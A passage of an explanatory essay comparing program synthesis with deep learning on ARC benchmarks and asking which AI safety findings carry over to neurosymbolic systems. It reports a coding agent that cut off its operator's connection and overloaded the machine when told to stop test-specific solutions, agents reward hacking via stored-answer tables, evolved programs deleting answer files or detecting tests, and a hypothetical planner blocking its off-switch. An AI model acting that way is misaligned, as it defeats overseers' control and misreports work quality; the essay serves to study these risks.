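The condition adds five symbols, or 25 bits at 5 bits each, so a search that weights programs by length would favour the plain rule by about 34 million to 1. A reader would also notice the condition at once. The objection that hostility requires extra length holds here, though not for simulated universes, because this program is too small to contain agents who could make the decision themselves.

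Systems that give less weight to length lose some of this protection. FunSearch, for example, uses length only to break ties, so a harmful condition that was never met during testing could survive, as other unnecessary code does. A reader would probably spot it in a 20-line function but could easily miss it among thousands of lines.

A planner in ordinary code is also fairly easy to inspect. The reader can find the loop that compares actions and see how it scores them. If the score comes from a neural network, the reader can tell from the code that the program is pursuing a goal, but not what the goal is. A designer can exclude such programs without relying on readers, because a simple mechanical check can confirm that a program calls no neural network and uses only approved operations. The computer that runs the program can also enforce a time limit.

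## Whether such systems will replace deep learning or be built on it

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wants to build a practical system with a similar preference for short programs. In January 2025, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a lab that aims to make program synthesis as important to AI as deep learning. If they succeed, future AI systems could store much of their knowledge in concise programs. Even if they fail, neural networks may write large amounts of code, which people would have to read instead.

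### Symbolic descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes small adjustments to the network's weights. It doesn't work directly on programs, because there is nothing halfway between `multiply` and `add`, and swapping one for the other can make a nearly correct program useless.

As a substitute, Chollet proposes "symbolic descent", a method for finding the most concise symbolic model that explains the data. Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of his interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, reports that he expects such models to need less data than neural networks, cost less to run and cope better with new situations. He gives the approach about a 10–15% chance of success.

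Ndea seems not to have published the algorithm or any results from it. Clément Bonnet, a researcher there, co-wrote the paper on NLI, the system in which token 231 shifts a list by one place. But Macfarlane and colleagues trained NLI by gradient descent, and people can't read its programs without decoding them, so it is weak evidence for Ndea's plan.

Ndea's plan may still include neural networks. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis* reported at the launch that Ndea considered deep learning and program synthesis equally important, and Y Combinator's *Ndea* describes a single architecture that combines pattern recognition with formal reasoning. In such a system, as in DreamCoder, the programs might be readable while the network that guides the search is not.

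### The record on ARC

The ARC puzzles help test whether program synthesis will replace deep learning or be built on it, because people have attempted them with program search, with language models and with combinations of the two. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares scores for these approaches. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 19% by brute-force search through programs, while the language model GPT-3 scored 0%. By October 2024, refined versions of that search had reached 36%, and the best language models that answered directly had reached 21%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, scored 43% by combining the two approaches. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them on the examples.

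Direct answers then scored higher. Within three months, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with extra computing power. ARC Prize released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and, in March 2026, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no stated rules or goals.

| | Program search without a language model | Language model answering or playing directly | Language model writing programs |
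|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, October 2024 | 36% | 21% | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1, later results | – | 87.5% (o3) | 52% (SOAR) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 13% (AlexNot) | 77% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 57% (Gemini 3.5 Flash), 87% (Frieder), 95% (Imbue) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 99% (Schema) |

Some of these scores come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones, so small differences mean little. SOAR, which ARC Prize honoured in 2025, trains an open language model on records of its own searches for programs.

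The two Gemini scores come from a controlled comparison in *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026). The same Gemini model attempted 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles both by answering directly and by writing programs that produce the answers, using a vocabulary of 91 functions. It solved 93 puzzles with direct answers. The best program-writing method solved 68, even though it included an evolutionary search to improve the programs. Direct answers were also allowed slightly more model calls, which accounts for some of the gap.

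The model usually found a program that fitted the examples, but often the wrong one. Of the 28 puzzles that only direct answers solved, 27 had at least one program that reproduced every example but failed on the new grid. Across the whole set, 106 puzzles had a program that fitted all the examples, and at least 38 of those still went unsolved. Readers therefore have less reason to trust a clear program that explains all the evidence than they might think.

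Better agents seem to reduce this cost. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open language model write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87% running on four modest graphics processors without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24% the year before.

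Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, put the best verified score at 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for one model:

| How Astra's earlier work carries over between moves | Best score | Cost of the run |
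|---|---|---|
| Astra writes notes and keeps the ones it chooses | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| The software preserves Astra's internal reasoning and condenses long histories | 99.9% | $18,817 |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its task. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. According to ARC Prize, the second harness only lets the model reuse its own earlier work, and the model still has to work out every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that the two changes in this harness tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

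### What deep learning was supposed to lack

In their 2024 talk, Chollet and Knoop said that language models retrieve memorised programs and fail at anything slightly unfamiliar. For example, a model could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, but only for shifts that are common online. Chollet argued that transformers are good at perception and intuition but unsuited to step-by-step reasoning, and that AI therefore needs a separate search through discrete programs.

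The results of late 2026 contradict much of this. Astra had never seen the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, yet on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. ARC Prize observed that Astra described each game with compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. So discrete symbols seem to help with unfamiliar problems, as Chollet said, but a neural network can learn to produce and use them without a separate search component.

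According to Summify, Chollet attributes recent progress to code giving models a checkable reward to train on, and he says success at such tasks doesn't show that models are better at handling novelty. He expected ARC-AGI-3 to measure that ability better, so Astra's score on it is hard to dismiss. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The strange new construction in the AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that models can already come up with such ideas.

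Knoop had also predicted that an outsider, rather than a commercial laboratory training huge models, would beat ARC, perhaps with a seven-billion-parameter model and under 10,000 lines of code. He was half right about the competition. Its winner, Yi-Chia Chen, entered as an individual, but Frieder's system relied on a 176-billion-parameter model that a company had trained.

Gary Marcus, who wrote about Cyc with Lenat, also wants symbolic methods to have a larger role. His main complaints about deep learning concern data, cost and reliability, and the evidence on each is mixed.

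Small networks can learn from very little data. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a transformer trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone beat the 36% that brute-force search had reached by 2024. But it scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half the score of AlexNot, which uses no neural network. The highest-scoring systems all depend on models trained on enormous amounts of text.

*Cost.* AlexNot is extremely cheap to run, but no purely symbolic system comes close to the best scores at any price.

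*Reliability.* Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 97.5% with one adapted to it. A model whose score depends so heavily on its harness is hard to call reliable. A neural network that works well in familiar scenes can also fail badly when someone moves the objects, as the robot experiments below show. Marcus's complaint is strongest on reliability, though the remedy in those experiments was code written by a language model.

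### Search, learning and computing power

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their insights about a problem into machines, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computing power then overtake these systems, as happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A hand-designed domain-specific language (DSL) is the sort of built-in knowledge that Sutton expected general methods to overtake.

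This doesn't count against program search in general, because Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. In Greenblatt's experiment, for example, each doubling of the number of programs per puzzle raised the score by roughly the same amount.

Gains of that kind soon become very expensive. Knoop estimated that beating ARC-AGI-1 by this method would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, about 49,000 times as many as Greenblatt used. He also said that computing gets about 100 times cheaper each decade. At that rate, it would take about 23 years for the larger search to cost as little as Greenblatt's. But o3 passed Greenblatt's score within months because OpenAI had improved what the model learned.

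Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found a similar limit. When they ran an evolutionary search on programs written by Gemini, it solved about nine more puzzles without further use of the model. But letting the search run four times as long made no difference in any of the 188 cases that had reached the original cutoff. The search solved nothing without a language model to supply starting programs. AlexNot's search did solve some puzzles, with help from handwritten pattern-matchers.

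More computation therefore helps program search most when the candidate programs are well chosen, and so far neural networks are the best at proposing them. Symbolic descent might change this, since it is meant to be a general learning method that also improves with more computation. Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect it to fail or to prefer it to gradient descent, which already works.

### Language models that write the symbolic part

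A third possibility is that deep learning stays and produces programs. A *coding agent* is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the error messages and try again. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to turn examples of a language model's reasoning into symbolic solvers. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, has a model write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema and 13% without it.

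A more demanding example comes from robotics. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, used coding agents to evolve the software that controls a simulated robot arm. Each candidate is a whole *repository*, meaning a set of files that work together. The search goes like this:

1. A coding agent receives an existing repository and a report on where it succeeded and failed.
2. The agent edits the files, tries out its changes in the simulator and submits a new version.
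3. If the new version does better on a few practice tasks, RHO tests it on a larger set.
4. RHO keeps every repository that is the best so far on at least one task, even if its average is poor.
5. At the end, the repository with the highest average becomes the robot's controller.

RHO's main run took 200 rounds and cost $2,821. The final controller succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70%) on seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, and it needs no new code from a language model while the robot is working. An earlier system had reached 68%, but it called language models up to 66 times per trial to correct its code as it went. When it had to write its code in one attempt, its success rate fell to 24%.

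Elmaaroufi and colleagues also tested a second RHO controller in scenes with moved objects or changed instructions. It succeeded 45% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0.5, two neural networks that control robots directly, succeeded 0% and 13% of the time. All these tests were in simulation, and the first controller fitted a nut onto a peg in only one of 100 attempts.

We can learn little from the finished code about how the agent behaved while writing it. In an early run, an agent wrote solutions that worked only for particular test trials. When the researchers told it to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer by starting endless copies of a process. In response, they separated the agents from the scoring system.

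### How much people could read

Chollet's plan, if it works, offers the best prospects for legibility. He suggests that the core of a generally intelligent system might be under 10,000 lines of code, which a careful reviewer could read in about 50 hours at 200 lines an hour. But that core would be the part that learns, and it would operate on a large knowledge base. The code that trains a neural network can also be short, and reading it reveals very little about what the network will learn. Whether people could understand Chollet's system would depend on the size of the models it found and on whether the concepts in them meant anything to people. Those models should be easier to study than a network of the same ability, because a preference for concise models would at least remove unnecessary parts.

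If language models continue to solve problems directly, there may be no program to read, only what the model writes down as it works. Even that text may become less common, judging by Astra's two scores. Astra kept its notes as text under the standard harness. With the other harness, which preserved reasoning that ARC Prize calls "opaque", it scored 37 points higher and cost about $7,000 less, so a developer who cares only about performance would choose that one.

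How easy a coding agent's program is to understand depends partly on whether it still calls the agent's model when it runs. RHO's controller for the seven tasks doesn't, so an engineer can read most of its decisions in the code. For example, it rejects a grasp unless the arm can reach both the object and the position it will lift the object to, and it switches to a different object detector when the first has low confidence. But neural networks still detect the objects, so the controller has the same grounding problem as the driving rules. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call the controllers "highly interpretable" but don't test whether people can predict what they do.

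Requiring a more orderly program reduced performance. Qwen3.6-27B, a small language model, succeeded 18% of the time when it had to write its controller as a *finite-state machine* (a fixed set of situations with explicit rules for moving between them), compared with 35% when it could organise the code freely. Finite-state machines are among the easiest programs to verify, so this is a real trade-off, although the evidence is one comparison with a fairly weak model.

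In other robot systems, a language model still chooses the actions. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), a programming agent writes a collection of tools that each carry out a complete movement, and developers freeze the code before testing. A language model then looks at the scene and chooses a tool and its settings. An engineer could read the code for a movement and perhaps prove that the arm never exceeds a safe speed, but would still have to understand the language model to predict whether the robot will pick up a cup or a knife.

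## Which safety findings about neural networks would still apply

Most recent experiments on AI safety use language models. If future systems search for programs instead, or pass a network's output to a reasoner, only some of the results will still apply. Which ones do depends on what causes each result: optimising a score, training on human text, the way a network stores information, or the pursuit of a goal.

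### Optimising a score

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, as some of AlphaEvolve's programs did. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for it in coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and some tests it can run while it works. Each visible test covers one feature. Hidden tests then combine features that the specification already requires to work together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. The measure of reward hacking is

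gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in about 2,000 runs with several leading models. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that need more than 25,000.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it passed more of the visible tests. Favoring shorter programs would have led to the same choice, since the table was less than half as long. But the table grows with every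 test, so with about three times as many tests it would have been longer than the compiler.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A programmer who wasn't good enough to build a working database might leave the same gap between visible and hidden test results, and stronger models had smaller gaps. The average gap is therefore better evidence that tests can mislead people than that agents cheat. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

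Reward hacking is much older than language models and doesn't require a neural network. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolutionary searches surprised the people running them. Several involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is the same loophole as in the Dafny example. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

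In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk, but they evolved to be tall and fall over, which gave them a high speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studies digital evolution, wanted to stop his digital organisms, small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment, which always supplied the same inputs, and to stop copying themselves there. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that copied faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the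 test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds across generations in the main environment.

Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common such failures are, but it does show that a search and a flawed score are enough to produce them. Researchers now worry that language models may behave differently when they detect a test, and Ofria's organisms did that without understanding what a test was. A purely symbolic search would therefore need hidden tests and a well-protected evaluator just as much as a neural network does.

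### Training on human text

Emergent misalignment probably depends on what language models learn from text. In 2025, researchers found that a little extra training on one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make a language model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the experiment's most informative control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the effect on unrelated subjects disappeared. Since the code was the same, the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

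A leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its original training text, and that the extra training strengthens the malicious ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open models with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into separate features. After the extra training, features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation were stronger, and features related to safety and to being an assistant were weaker. Adjusting a single feature could raise a normal model's rate of misalignment to as much as 62%, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal.

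It is less clear which text is responsible. Vetter and colleagues found that further training on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, although artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the material about AI in the original training text. This changed how the models normally behaved, but all four still became misaligned after further training on each of three harmful datasets. Both studies used models that had learned from human writing, so researchers have not isolated human text as the cause. Still, emergent misalignment has no obvious way to arise in a search like AlexNot's, which learns nothing from text and has no characters to imitate.

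Readable *chains of thought*, the step-by-step notes that a language model writes before it answers, also depend on human text, because models learn to reason in words from people's writing. Even language models may not keep their reasoning readable, since Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 relied on reasoning that ARC Prize calls opaque. A program search instead leaves a complete and accurate list of the candidates it tried and their scores, but the list contains no reasons. EvoTrace had such records for 121 searches and still needed new experiments to find out why programs had improved.

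### Looking inside a network

Some findings are about a network's internal activity, and the methods behind them have nothing to act on in an ordinary program. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides a clear example. Its authors identified a few directions in a model's residual stream that malicious characters from four unrelated subjects had in common. They could remove these directions from the model's internal state while it was training. For a single direction u of length 1, removing it from a state h works like this:

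new h = h − (u · h)u

The edit that stopped Qwen from looping used a similar formula, except that it reversed the direction in the weights instead of removing it from the state. These were the results:

| What the researchers did | Rate of broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the harmful data | 27.7% |
| The same, with the directions removed from the internal state | 0.0% |
| The same, with the directions removed from the weight updates | 26.6% |
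| No harmful training, but the directions added to the internal state | up to 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the directions cause the wider misalignment in that model, because removing them prevents it and adding them produces it.

Researchers can also use a network's internal activity to predict misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activity as the models read test questions, before any harmful training, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A classifier that reads a network's internal activity in this way is called a *probe*.

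Programs have their own analysis tools. *Data-flow analysis* traces which inputs can affect which outputs. If it finds no route from a patient's postcode to a treatment decision, the postcode can't affect the decision, whereas a neural-network probe that finds no sign of the postcode may have missed it. *Program slicing* removes every line that can't affect a chosen output, much as researchers cut a sparse network down to the circuit for one task.

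*Adversarial inputs* are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a network fail. The nearest equivalent for a program is an input that triggers a bug. *Fuzzing* looks for such inputs by running the program on huge numbers of generated examples. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown and follows every branch of the code. For the rule that returns 3x + 1 for numbers up to 1,000 and 0 for anything larger, it records both branches and the condition for each. An SMT solver can then find an input where the answer isn't 3x + 1, such as 1,001, which tests on numbers up to 1,000 would miss.

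These tools become less reliable as programs grow. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has over a billion possible paths. The tools also can't check grounding, which is whether a program's symbols match the things they stand for. In a car that passes a neural network's output to fixed rules, an attacker can alter the camera's input without changing the rules.

### Pursuing a goal

Arguments about goal-directed agents don't depend on how the agent works inside. Suppose a program plans a warehouse robot's day by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing the one that delivers the most boxes. It predicts that the robot will deliver 40 boxes if an operator can switch it off at noon, and 80 if it first blocks the switch. It will block the switch, although nobody gave it a goal of staying on. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with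 very different goals would all benefit from things like staying switched on and gaining resources. The result would be the same whether the planner was a neural network or a few lines of readable code, as long as its model of the world included the operator and the switch.

Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that the danger comes from preferences about how the world ends up, but an agent can also care about how it acts along the way, like a person who wants to be a good friend. He expects very capable AI to have some preferences about outcomes but thinks it could also have preferences about its own actions. If the code is readable, an engineer might be able to check which kinds the score contains.

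The experimental support for these arguments comes mostly from language models. One example, the RHO coding agent that cut off its operator's connection, was a single incident, not a controlled test, and a language model might do such a thing because it is pursuing a goal or because it is imitating something in its training text. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* objects more generally that the original arguments concern powerful agents that model the world and act to change it, and that nobody has shown that today's training methods produce such agents. If so, reassuring results from language models are as hard to extrapolate as worrying ones. The title is too strong for 2026, now that language models carry out long tasks by themselves, but a language model's good behavior is still weak evidence about how a planner that never learned from people would behave.

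### Three kinds of system

The table applies these findings to a program written by a language model, a network that feeds a reasoner, and a program search with no neural network. For each, it shows whether the evidence is about the generator, the artefact or both.

| What the finding depends on | Program written by a language model | Network feeding a reasoner | Pure program search |
|---|---|---|---|
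| Optimising a score | Both: the agent can find exploits, and its code contains them | Both: training rewards right answers, and the network keeps any shortcut | Both: the search selects exploits, and the program contains them |
| Human text | Generator, and also the artefact if it calls the model when it runs | Artefact, if the network learned from human text | Neither |
| A network's internal format | Generator; program analysis covers the artefact | Artefact, but only the network; program analysis covers the rules | Neither; program analysis covers the artefact |
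| Pursuing a goal | Both in theory; the experiments are on the generator | Artefact in theory, if the reasoner makes plans | Artefact in theory, if the program makes plans; very few experiments |

When an ordinary language model writes the program, nearly all current safety research still applies to that model. Inspecting the program gives people a second chance to catch a problem. Anyone who opened the fake C compiler would find thousands of lines of stored answers. A subtle security flaw written by a model with emergent misalignment would be much harder to spot, so evidence about the model helps people decide how carefully to inspect its programs.

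Reasoning shortcuts in a network that feeds a reasoner are equivalent to reward hacking, because training scores only the final answers. The results about human text are relevant to a language model that translates questions into logic, but not to a small network that learned only to recognise digits.

Recent research applies least to pure program search. It avoids some known problems, such as emergent misalignment, but researchers have looked for problems in far fewer program-search systems than neural networks, and none of the program-search systems they studied was as capable as a leading language model.

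### Whether work on present methods would transfer

In 2016, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI built without new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that powerful AI would be built this way at more than 10%. Researchers could start at once, because they already had similar systems to study. He also thought that safety work matters more if powerful AI arrives soon, because there is less time to prepare. AI that arrives soon is also more likely to use existing methods, in his view. He roughly guessed that an hour of work is worth ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years.

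He also argued that having to guess the future design makes the work less productive only by a limited factor. Suppose several designs are possible and the most likely has a one-in-four chance. Work on that design then has a one-in-four chance of being useful, so knowing the right design in advance would make the work at most four times as productive. Some of the work would probably be useful for other designs too. The first part of this argument is weaker if nobody has thought of the future design yet, because then there may be no likely candidate to work on.

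Christiano expected reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to produce prosaic AI. Language models then became the dominant approach, which is a modest test of the argument. Reward hacking was a problem before this change and still is, but nobody in 2016 could have studied emergent misalignment in a large language model.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also assumes that the current paradigm will continue, but defines it broadly as systems that use large amounts of computation and data for learning and search. DreamCoder and AlphaEvolve would fit this definition. The approach requires an accurate way to judge whether an AI's actions are good or bad, and a program search needs an evaluator that can do the same.

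Byrnes expects a much sharper break. He doesn't predict a return to symbolic AI. He expects "brain-like" AI, a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, in which a system learns a model of the world and plans with it. His main argument is that language models mostly behave decently because they imitate people. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof:

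| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10^−50 |
| After training on human text | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Training on text contributes about 156 bits of a language model's ability, and everything afterwards contributes about 8. On these figures, imitation supplies about 95% of the ability, though Byrnes says 99%. The model also picks up people's habits and values by imitating them. A brain-like AI would instead get its goals from a reward function written in code, so Byrnes expects the failures that Lehman and colleagues collected to return in much more capable systems. Results about personas and chains of thought would be of little use for such an AI.

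He also thinks such an AI would keep learning while in use, so a test would show only what it was like when tested. A weaker AI couldn't supervise it by checking occasional decisions, because the weaker AI would lack everything the stronger one had learned since. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that the new kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and perhaps much faster. Safety researchers would therefore have to prepare their methods and tests before the approach looked important.

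Byrnes thought language models would remain productivity tools and not become independent researchers, because imitation could not take them beyond existing human knowledge. The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 did go beyond it, which weakens that part of the case. A new paradigm now seems less necessary for powerful AI, but his warning is still relevant, because he also said people should worry more about language models scheming if later training came to supply more of their ability.

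Like the AI that Byrnes describes, program search doesn't imitate people and uses an evaluator written in code. But a finished program can stay fixed, so an inspection remains valid until someone changes the program. DreamCoder is closer to Byrnes's concern while it is still learning, because each new routine can change which programs it finds next.

Byrnes does see a place for readable code in the reward function. He suspects that human genes build kindness and respect for norms into the brain through the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he hopes to find a similar reward function for AI. That would make the goal readable, but what the AI learned while pursuing it could still be as hard to read as any neural network.

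### Why few safety researchers study neurosymbolic systems

A user of the forum LessWrong asked about this neglect in *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* The user was studying HOUDINI, which combines small neural networks using standard operations such as `map`, and suggested that people could at least understand how the pieces fit together. One reply was just a link to Wentworth's argument that symbolic systems aren't easier to interpret.

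Another participant asked who would change the industry's direction even if a safer design existed, and said that 77% of venture funding was going to existing AI approaches, with 26% going to OpenAI alone. A third person replied that a new company could do it, and that a design with strong safety guarantees would have no trouble attracting money or staff. This person thought the real obstacle was that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but still called the lack of alignment research on such systems a big mistake. They blamed it on the work seeming too difficult and on researchers preferring problems that are easier to study.

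The participant who asked about funding agreed that the company could find money, but doubted that it could build powerful AI before the leading laboratories did. A better plan might be to show that the method works, is safer and causes only modest delays, and then persuade a leading laboratory to adopt it, perhaps by selling the company.

Both sides mostly discussed neurosymbolic AI as a replacement for deep learning, which is the hardest case to make. Another reason for the neglect may be that people think these systems have no alignment problems of their own, though reasoning shortcuts are one. Researchers can study reasoning shortcuts, and how language models mistranslate sentences into logic, without competing with the leading laboratories, because systems with these problems already exist.
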